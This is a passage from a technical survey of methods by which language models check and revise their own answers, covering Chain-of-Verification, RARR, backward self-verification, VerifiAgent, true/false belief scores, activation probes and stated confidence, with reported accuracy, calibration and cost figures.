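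The same kind of feedback can catch contradictions between answers to different questions, the problem BeliefBank originally addressed. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 case files, such as a meeting schedule with room limits, and asked several related questions about each. After every answer, a solver checks whether it fits the case file and the earlier answers. If it doesn't, the model receives the conflicting statements and revises. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets free of contradictions rose from 0.56 to 0.94, and accuracy on single questions rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Voting over 20 samples gave slightly better accuracy, 0.86, but only 0.63 of the sets were free of contradictions. Voting also took 2.75 times as long as a plain answer, compared with 1.55 times for the solver method. Results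 on gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B were similar.

The solver again improved consistency more than accuracy. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step, without the solver, already brought its accuracy to 0.84. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy as 0.68 and consistency as 0.62, without explaining the difference.

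*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) shows that an answer can be wrong even when the system's stored beliefs are consistent. In its tests, a user adds conditions to a scheduling, seating or logic problem over four to ten turns, and the system keeps a formal record of them. A solver checks that the record is free of contradictions and that the latest answer respects it. If either check fails, the model gets up to two more tries. This raised accuracy over the best method without such feedback by 1.8 points (Qwen3-8B) to 15.0 points (gpt-oss-20b).

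On all four open-weight models tested, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that contradicted a consistent record. For example, the record might state that Bob is not available on Tuesday, and the model would schedule him for Tuesday. A checker that looked only for contradictions among the stored beliefs would have missed nearly all of these errors. Kawada's system detected them, but the models were bad at fixing them. After such a warning, Qwen3-8B reached a correct answer 4.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33.3%. The warning doesn't name the condition that the answer violated, and Kawada proposes adding it.

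## Chain-of-Verification and RARR: checking claims one question at a time

REFLEX compares hundreds of a model's statements with one another. A simpler check is to turn each claim in an answer into a question, answer that question separately, and see whether the new answer matches the claim. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) has the base model answer its own checking questions. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) searches the web for the answers instead.

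### Draft, question, answer, rewrite

In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), one model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and rewrites the draft to match those answers. CoVe has no belief score and no gate, so the model runs all four steps every time.

Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT for politicians born in New York City. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The model then answers a separate checking question about each politician's birthplace, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The rewritten list leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg and begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

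The model could state the right birthplaces but still wrote the wrong list, because finding people born in a given city is harder than recalling a named person's birthplace. With Llama 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, about 17% of the names in the drafted lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. CoVe uses these more accurate answers to correct the draft.

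The wording of the questions matters too. When asked for Fumio Kishida's date of birth, ChatGPT gave July 29, 1957, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. On the harder of two list tasks, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions.

### Keeping the draft out of sight

A language model predicts each token from everything in its prompt. If the draft is in the prompt, a false claim in it makes the same false claim more likely in the answer to a checking question. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tested several versions of the question-answering step:

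- **Joint:** one prompt produces both the questions and their answers, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** the model writes the questions with the draft in view, then answers them under a new prompt that contains only the questions.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
- **Factor+revise:** after factored answering, a further prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft's claim and labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

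Hiding the draft makes the model retrieve the fact again, though it adds no knowledge. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes the effect as making the model more likely to catch errors than to rationalize them. In the biography task, the prompt for the final rewrite describes the checking answers as coming "from another source", although the same model wrote them.

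The tests with Llama 65B used 56 list questions like the one about New York, another 55 based on Wikipedia categories (such as Mexican animated horror films), 418 questions with several short answers, and a set of biographies. Precision here is the share of listed names that are right. FActScore is the percentage of facts in a text that an automatic checker finds supported.

| Version | Birthplace lists (precision) | Category lists (precision) | Short answers (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
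|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

The versions that hid the draft did better than the joint version on every task. There were too few list questions to conclude much from the differences between the two-step and factored versions.

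Part of the gain in precision comes from giving shorter answers. The average draft of a birthplace list had 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones, while the two-step version had 0.38 and 0.68, or about one name in total. It removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction. The results were better for biographies. Factor+revise cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3, which works out to a drop in unsupported facts from about 7 to 3.5, while supported facts stayed at roughly 9.

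### Hiding a number and recovering it

Arithmetic problems contain few outside facts to ask about. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, check an answer by working backward from it. The model samples several candidate answers. For each candidate, the layer adds the answer to the problem as if it were given, hides one of the original numbers, and asks the model to work it out. If the candidate is right, the model should be able to recover the hidden number.

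The layer hides each number in turn and repeats each attempt, because a single try often leaves candidates tied. The score for a candidate answer y is

score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[the model's value for number r on try p is the original value],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest score wins. With two numbers and ten tries for each, the maximum is 20.

Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The model samples two answers, 18 and 2. To test 18, the layer replaces Jackie's 10 with X and adds the condition that Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam. Solving this gives X = 26, not 10. With the answer 2, X is 10. In the published example, the model recovers the 10 four times with the answer 2 and once with the answer 18, so the layer returns 2.

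The single recovery for 18 suggests a weakness in the check. A model that misread 18 as the total number of apples would calculate 18 − 8 = 10 and confirm the wrong answer. The check catches calculation errors better than misreadings that the model repeats in both directions.

For questions without numbers to hide, the layer prompts the model to judge whether all the statements, including the answer, are correct, and counts how often the model replies "True". The gains were smaller on these questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% to 65.1%. Self-consistency alone reached 78.0% with the same model, and using the backward check to choose between the two most frequent answers added only 0.3 points. The weaker code-davinci-001 gained 0.1 points over a single attempt.

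That is a small gain for so much computation. Weng and colleagues sampled five answers and tried ten times to recover each hidden number. A problem with two numbers and five different answers takes 110 calls: 5 to generate the answers, 5 to restate them as conditions and 100 to recover the numbers. If the five samples contain only two different answers, it still takes 47 calls.

### RARR: looking the answers up

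Asking a model again will not correct an error it makes consistently. Suppose the base model from the earlier example wrote that Upton Sinclair won the 1930 Nobel Prize for Literature. A factored question about who won that prize may well produce "Upton Sinclair" again, and CoVe would then treat the error as confirmed. Checking the answer against a list of prizewinners does not depend on the model's knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the same warning about specialized fields such as engineering, where CoVe relies only on what the model already knows. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the value of revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked.

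RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, takes a finished text from any model and edits it to agree with web pages. Its own steps run on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM generates questions covering the text's claims three times, and RARR pools the questions. For each question, RARR retrieves five pages through Google Search, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.

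PaLM then takes the questions one by one. It states the answers implied by the text and by the passage, and judges whether they agree. If they disagree, it edits the text, changing as little as possible. In one example, the text gives February 24, 2014 as the premiere date of the television series *Millie Inbetween*. A passage gives October 1, so PaLM changes only the date. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the original text. At the end, it lists up to five passages as sources.

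The agreement check prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, PaLM replaced ocean currents with ships' ballast water in a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved passage described ballast water as a common route for marine species in general and did not contradict the original sentence.

Searching with a neutral question can also find different evidence than searching with the claim itself. One text stated that California grows the most peaches. Searching with that sentence found an article repeating the claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina. Using a question here serves the same purpose as hiding the draft. RARR has no procedure for judging which article is right.

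### Attribution and preservation

One of the two measures Gao and colleagues used was attribution, the share of sentences that human annotators judged to be fully supported by the listed sources. A sentence counts as supported only if a reader would accept it with "according to these sources" in front.

An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole text with a retrieved page. The other measure, preservation, guards against that:

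preservation = intent × max(1 − characters changed / original length, 0).

Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the edit completely preserves the original text's purpose, and 0 otherwise. The number of characters changed is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing 20 characters of a 200-character text therefore scores 0.9, or 0 if intent is 0.

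The comparison below includes EFEC, an earlier model trained to edit text, which used the same retrieved passages. Each set has 150 texts, and all figures are percentages.

| Texts | Attribution before | After RARR | After EFEC | Preservation, RARR | Preservation, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, factual answers | 35.4 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 83.1 | 10.4 |
| PaLM, reasoning chains | 24.5 | 31.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 3.8 |
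| LaMDA, dialogue replies | 13.2 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 78.1 | 23.7 |

EFEC scored better than RARR on attribution largely because it deleted text. Given two sentences about an Indian pay commission, EFEC kept only the year the commission was created, while RARR corrected the year of the commission's report. But RARR still left more than half of sentences without full support, because it tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for.

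Better attribution does not necessarily make answers more accurate. To test this, Gao and colleagues had PaLM extract a final answer from each text before and after editing. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% on the factual questions but fell by up to 2.6% on the reasoning questions across the editors tested. One reasoning chain included the claim that Homer Simpson has five fingers and concluded that he can count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A layer that checks claims separately does not detect when correcting one claim undermines the next. Systems that check typed reasoning steps try to solve this problem.

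### When the evidence is wrong or irrelevant

Retrieval can also introduce errors into correct text. RARR changed a true statement that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992 because it found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. The page was accurate but irrelevant to the original broadcast.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) isolates this kind of damage by using only questions the model already answers correctly. Misleading passages led to wrong answers, more often with Llama-3.1 than with GPT-4o. Models also became more confident when misleading passages made up only part of the evidence, so a confidence-based gate might miss the new errors.

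The quality of a search matters as much as having one. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) ran CoVe and RARR with GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries. They estimated how strongly each corrected summary contradicted a human-written one. For RARR, the average contradiction score was 40% when the model used its own knowledge, 32% with snippets from Google Search and 19% with the original article. The corresponding scores for CoVe were 42%, 34% and 18%.

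Searching did less well on another measure, a language model judge's rating of factuality. RARR's summaries scored 62 out of 100 when they relied on the model's own knowledge, and 49 to 60 with the three search engines. Passages from full web pages did worse than snippets from Google or Bing because they brought irrelevant material into the summaries. The experiment therefore gives clearer support for correcting a summary against its source article than against search results.

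A direct falsehood can also stop a system from looking further. In *DRNOISE* (2026), research agents (models that run their own searches) face a document that states a wrong answer outright, while they must piece the right answer together from records. One agent solved 12 of 100 tasks in this setup. It solved 63 when a report stating the truth directly replaced one of the indirect routes to the answer, and 91 when it was given all the evidence along with the false document. The agent could usually work out the truth from the records but often stopped before it had found them all.

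### Newer models and other tools

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on about 100 questions per benchmark. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, RARR raised accuracy by 4.7 points and CoVe by 2.3. On grade-school arithmetic, CoVe raised accuracy by 5.8 points and RARR by 2.5, but simply prompting the models to reason step by step raised it by 5.5.

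Both methods gained the most on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose by over 18 points. Starting accuracy there was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from fixing unusable answers rather than wrong reasoning. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which already corrects itself while reasoning, changed little on most benchmarks when it revised without outside evidence.

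For calculation and logic, running a program can be more useful than finding a document. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) reads through a solution for gaps and contradictions, then chooses among a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine to test the result. One problem asks for the smallest n such that exactly half of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/n have terminating decimals. GPT-4o counted six such fractions and answered 10, though 6 is not half of 10. GPT-4o also did VerifiAgent's read-through, and accepted every step. The Python program then returned 12, the correct answer, and VerifiAgent rejected the solution.

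VerifiAgent was more useful on mathematics than on questions it had to look up. With GPT-4o as both solver and checker, its verdicts were right 85% of the time on MATH (competition problems), 77% on ProverQA (logic puzzles) and 84% on StrategyQA (general-knowledge questions). Accepting every answer would have scored 69%, 75% and 84%, the rates at which GPT-4o answered correctly. So on StrategyQA, where VerifiAgent relied entirely on the search engine, its verdicts were no more accurate than accepting every answer. The backward check from Weng and colleagues scored 82%, 75% and 79% on the same three benchmarks.

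Han and colleagues then used VerifiAgent's verdicts to decide when to stop sampling. GPT-4o generated up to ten answers per question, stopping when VerifiAgent accepted one. If it accepted none, they used the most frequent answer. The dollar costs per question include both solving and checking.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote over 10 samples | VerifiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.4%, $0.018 | 73.5%, $0.175 | 74.0%, $0.047 |
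| ProverQA | 75.3%, $0.003 | 77.0%, $0.025 | 77.3%, $0.024 |
| StrategyQA | 84.2%, $0.008 | 85.6%, $0.089 | 86.0%, $0.022 |

VerifiAgent beat voting by only one or two questions per benchmark, so its real advantage is the lower cost on MATH and StrategyQA. It needed only 1.3 to 1.6 attempts on average. For mathematics, a stronger solver was better value, since OpenAI's o3-mini got 87.9% right in one attempt for $0.007. Adding VerifiAgent raised this to only 88.3% with the weaker GPT-4o as checker, but to 91.4% with the stronger o1-mini.

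After the checker rejected a solution, GPT-4o did better by writing a new one than by editing the old one. Given the checker's explanation of the error, it reached 74.9% accuracy on MATH and 77.0% on ProverQA with new solutions, compared with 72.3% and 74.7% with edited ones. The ProverQA score for edited solutions was slightly below GPT-4o's score without any checking.

### Extra calls and waiting time

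The number of calls that CoVe and RARR make depends mainly on n, the number of checking questions. The counts below exclude the call that produces the draft and assume the text is short enough to handle in one piece. For biographies, CoVe writes its questions and revisions passage by passage, which adds calls.

| Method | Extra model calls | With 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe, joint | 2 | 2 |
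| CoVe, two-step | 3 | 3 |
| CoVe, factored | n + 2 | 12 |
| CoVe, factor+revise | 2n + 2 | 22 |
| RARR | n + 3 + number of edits | 13 to 23, plus 10 searches |

VerifiAgent doesn't make a fixed number of model calls, because it decides how many tools to use and needs another call to interpret each result. Factored CoVe can answer all its questions in parallel, but RARR has to check its questions in order because each check uses the text as revised by earlier edits.

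A gate can reserve this work for doubtful answers, but it adds computation of its own. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of RARR only on answers flagged by a score, which is based on the model's confidence in its answer and the answer's similarity to ten extra samples. The system therefore starts ten extra generations for every question, including those it never sends for correction. With Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the gate flagged 14.4% of one-sentence answers and 55.5% of paragraph-length ones. On one graphics processor handling 32 questions at a time, a standard implementation took an average of 11.4 seconds for a short answer and 46.6 seconds for a long one. The slowest 5% of short answers took about 54 seconds or more.

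Li and colleagues cut the averages to 7.5 and 38.0 seconds without changing the checking procedure. Their system shares computation among samples that begin with the same words, stops sampling once the remaining samples can't change the gate's decision, and reuses unchanged stretches of the old answer during editing. It also starts the next evidence check early, then discards and repeats it if an edit has changed the text. In a test on 256 further questions, with numerical variation between runs removed, the system flagged the same answers as the standard implementation and returned identical final texts. Li and colleagues do not report how many of those texts were right.

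## Asking the same model whether its answer is true

Chain-of-Verification can take a dozen or more extra calls to check one answer. Showing the model its whole answer and asking whether it is true takes much less compute. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt gives the question and the proposed answer, then two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score, which they call P(True), is the probability that the model picks (A).

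On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and programming tasks, answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when answers were short.

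### From log-scores to a belief score

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a log-score, a raw number that it then converts into a probability. The true/false score depends only on the difference between two of them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(log-score of True − log-score of False)).

This is the logistic function, and it gives the same result as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), the formula that Xie and colleagues used with "Yes" and "No".

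Suppose the model has answered "Upton Sinclair", and the log-scores are 3.1 for "True" and 4.0 for "False". The difference is −0.9, so the score is 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or about 0.29. A difference of 0 would give 0.5, a difference of 2 would give 0.88, and a difference of 5 would give 0.993.

The formula works only if the model's next token is its verdict. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that some models start with formatting such as asterisks, and reasoning models start with a special thinking token. For those models, the layer has to search the response for the first "True" or "False" and read the probabilities there.

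### Is it better than the likelihood of the answer?

A model's token probabilities already provide a belief score without a second call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether the true/false question adds enough to justify that call. The models were Phi-2, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, TinyLlama-1.1B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions were multiple-choice and came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

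For each option, Phalod averaged the log probabilities of the tokens. The option with the highest average became the model's answer. To get a confidence score, he exponentiated the averages and scaled them to add up to 1. He also tried the same procedure with sums instead of averages.

Averaging token scores instead of summing them can greatly change the resulting confidence. Suppose two options have four tokens each, with sums of −4 and −8. The sums give the first option a confidence of 0.98, but the averages, −1 and −2, give it only 0.73. Summing counts each additional token as further evidence, and averaging discards this information.

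The table gives the AUROC of each score. The AUROC for the true/false score is measured on answers selected by average likelihood, while the AUROC for summed likelihood is measured on answers selected by summed likelihood.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: true/false | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: true/false | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
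| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, the true/false score was far better than average likelihood for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. If a system using Qwen2.5-7B could tolerate errors in 10% of its answers, it could answer 0.9% of the questions with average likelihood, 33.4% with summed likelihood, and 46.3% with the true/false score. On TruthfulQA, however, the true/false score was worse than average likelihood for three of the five models and worse than summed likelihood for all five. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones.

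Average likelihood is a weak baseline on ARC. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 for every model, and with Qwen2.5-7B it chose the wrong option on 40% of the questions. When asked, the same model could tell most of these errors from right answers, so some of them probably came from the method of choosing answers. A layer built on a better method would have fewer such errors to catch. With Phi-2, summed likelihood had a lower AUROC than the true/false score. But when the system answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, summed likelihood had the lower error rate, 25.3% compared with 26.8%, probably because it chose better answers.

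The DeepSeek model's poor results may also reflect the set-up, which required an immediate verdict from a model trained to reason at length before answering. It got only 27.8% of the ARC questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The wording of the question can also matter. Phalod tried a second prompt that differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the task as an audit. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548, below that of average likelihood, to 0.620, slightly above it. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

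### Why a model endorses its own errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model answered each one briefly, without reasoning, and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct, and the model replied "Y" or "N". Finally, they showed it both the answer and the verdict and had it answer the question again.

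Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. As with Chain-of-Verification, a false belief that leads the model to an answer can also lead it to approve that answer. Its errors are a biased sample of wrong answers, because they are the ones it found most plausible.

Both studies found evidence for this second reason. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge samples from smaller models more easily. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o and used d′ to measure how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no separation. Gemma's d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for GPT-4o's absurd ones. A stronger checker may not share the solver's false beliefs. Explicit Strategy Verification tests this possibility by giving the same checks to both.

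A score can be useful even if the model labels most of its errors as true, as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones. In Phalod's results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, for example, the true/false score had a larger calibration error than average likelihood (0.239 against 0.166) but ranked the answers much better.

Gemma's verdicts would also make a good gate. Of 1,000 answers, about 755 are right and 245 wrong. An "N" verdict flags roughly 78 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, so wrong answers are flagged at 16 times the rate of right ones. By the test given earlier, revising the flagged answers therefore raises accuracy unless the damage rate is more than about five times the repair rate.

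The reply doesn't help with errors that score as high as the model's best answers. The gate above misses 167 of the 245 errors, and a stricter threshold would catch more of them but also flag more correct answers. The reply also holds only if the ranking is good, which it was not for TinyLlama on TruthfulQA.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, but checking may not account for the whole gain. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were usually longer and often included reasoning, so the extra text may have helped. The experiment has no control in which the model reasons without seeing a verdict. Scoring is also uncertain, since GPT-4o's judgments agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers.

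### What the activations just after the answer predict

Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would endorse (AUROC 0.481), but its stated confidence did (0.737). So Gemma uses information besides token probabilities when it judges a finished answer, and the extra call can add something those probabilities don't provide.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for this information in the activations at the line break after the answer in the checking prompt. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so at the line break the model has processed the question and the whole answer but not the request to check it. The researchers trained linear probes on these activations to make three predictions, then compared the probes with the best combination of signals visible from outside the model, such as stated confidence and token probabilities.

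| Prediction | AUROC, outside signals | AUROC, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model call its answer correct? | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Will it change a wrong answer? | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| If it changes a wrong answer, will the new one be right? | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows concern what the model will do, and high values there don't mean that it judges correctly. The third row matters most for repair. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had admitted the error. None of the outside signals predicted which changes would succeed, and the activations did so only slightly better than chance. Activations were more predictive for Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.774 against 0.568 for the outside signals.

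A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They first replaced the input representations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer the model was judging. This reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on the 1,000 questions in this test. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring those at the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring those at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from them.

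The signal at the line break is therefore enough to restore most of the model's ability to detect errors. It is not necessary, because replacing it with an average while leaving everything else intact had no effect. Replacing the signal at the last token of the answer in the same way severely disrupted detection in the earlier and middle layers, and replacing both did more damage than replacing either alone. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal. These interventions tested only detection, so the evidence about which errors the model can fix is still correlational. LiLaVe, a small scorer trained on activations, uses this kind of information to decide when to revise.

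### Stated confidence and how it responds to evidence

Most commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so a layer built on one often has to prompt it for a confidence rating in words or numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this rating to the same line break. When they copied Gemma 3 27B's activations there from a high-confidence question to a low-confidence one, its stated confidence rose, and the reverse swap lowered it. So the model had formed the assessment before it reached the request for a rating.

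The rating's usefulness varies with the task. On 100 TriviaQA questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for models from two families. On 50 graduate-level GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between stated confidence and correctness, and 0.19 for the true/false score. The rating also depends on the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts for the same fixed answers, the ratings changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, moving 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

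A good belief score should also rise with supporting evidence, fall with counterevidence and stay the same when the added material is irrelevant. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* by adding passages to questions and recording the model's answer and stated confidence. The supporting passages came from the datasets. They made conflicting evidence by replacing every sentence with a false counterpart, and contradictory evidence by keeping the supporting passage and adding false counterparts of half its sentences. Coincidental evidence gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess. The figures below are percentages for SciQ, a set of science questions.

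| Evidence | GPT-3.5-turbo confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Supporting | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Contradictory | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Coincidental | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Confidence rose with supporting evidence, as it should. It fell with irrelevant passages, which should have made no difference. Accuracy also fell, however, so the drop in confidence was partly warranted. Contradictory evidence had almost the same effect as purely supporting evidence. The models still found the right answer in it, but their confidence did not reflect the contradiction.

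The worst case was GPT-3.5-turbo on grade-school arithmetic. When Kim and colleagues supplied false worked solutions, accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while average confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1%. A filter based on stated confidence could miss nearly all of these errors.

The test is flawed as a measure of belief because the model could change its answer when it saw the evidence. If a false passage leads it to switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts", its confidence applies to chloroplasts, so a high rating doesn't show that it ignored the evidence against mitochondria. A cleaner test would ask about the same answer before and after the evidence. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), the true/false score barely moved when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and it moved mainly when a false alternative contradicted the answer. Ignoring repetition is sensible,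 but a score that responds to a false contradiction can lead a layer to revise a correct answer.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training a model to rate its confidence can change how it reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B solve a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, ten times each. The training label for each problem was the percentage of answers that were right, so seven out of ten gave a confidence of 70. They trained each model to produce this number after its answer, without training it directly on the reasoning or the answer.

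After training, 20% of the Llama model's solutions showed it checking its work, with recalculations or phrases such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%. These checks were most common in solutions with low stated confidence, and solutions in the lowest confidence group were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. Accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.506 to 0.813. On competition mathematics, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%.

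Training with random confidence labels removed most of the gains in accuracy and length on the arithmetic problems, so the content of the labels mattered. Producing the real labels required known correct answers. The trained model wrote 27% more on the arithmetic problems and 34% more on the competition problems, but Jang and colleagues did not compare it with an untrained model given the same number of tokens.

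For ratings of 30 or below, they also told the model that its confidence was low and asked for a different approach. Accuracy rose by 55 percentage points among the 143 problems rated 10, and by 21 points among the 29 rated 30. They did not test a second attempt without the warning. Most answers with such low ratings are probably wrong, so even a plain retry could correct many answers and spoil few.

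### Using the odds to guide generation

A verdict can also influence which answer the model writes. For this, *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses the odds of a favorable verdict, which are the probability that the model marks its solution correct divided by the probability that it marks the solution wrong. Cheng, Lin and Yang tested the base and chat-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 competition mathematics problems.

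One of their methods starts with a complete solution, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, odds of new version / odds of old version).

If the old solution has a score of 0.8, its odds are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The method always accepts a rewrite with a score of 0.9, which has odds of 9, and accepts one with a score of 0.5, which has odds of 1, a quarter of the time. Occasionally accepting a lower-scoring rewrite keeps the process from getting stuck on the first solution the model scores highly. After ten steps, average accuracy was 55.2% for the base version, compared with 48.8% for ordinary generation. For the chat version, it was 81.5%, compared with 80.1%.

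The methods being compared use different amounts of computation. If the cuts fall halfway through on average, ten rewrites generate about as much text as five more solutions, plus a verdict on each. Cheng and colleagues report no token counts or running times.

Results got worse when the researchers used the same odds to drop unpromising solutions before they were finished. Accuracy for the base version fell to 33.7%, and 100 attempts at a problem produced only about 13 distinct answers on average. This method can't recover a line of reasoning that it dropped because of a bad early verdict.

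Odds also work as weights in a vote among finished solutions, and they were the most reliable of the weights that Cheng and colleagues tried. However, they give overconfident verdicts a lot of influence. A solution that scores 0.99 has odds of 99, so it outvotes 24 solutions that score 0.8 and agree on another answer.

### One scoring call against a full revision

Suppose a question takes 100 tokens, the answer 300 and the checking instruction 50. A scoring call reads 450 tokens and writes one. A revision reads about 450 and writes another 300. The scoring call is much faster because a model processes input tokens in parallel but writes output tokens one at a time.

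Revising all 1,000 answers means reading 450,000 tokens and writing 300,000. Scoring all of them and revising only the 93 that Gemma's verdicts would flag means reading about 492,000 tokens and writing about 29,000, which is 9% more reading and about 90% less writing. Likelihood scores take even less computation, because the model computes the probabilities while it produces the answer.

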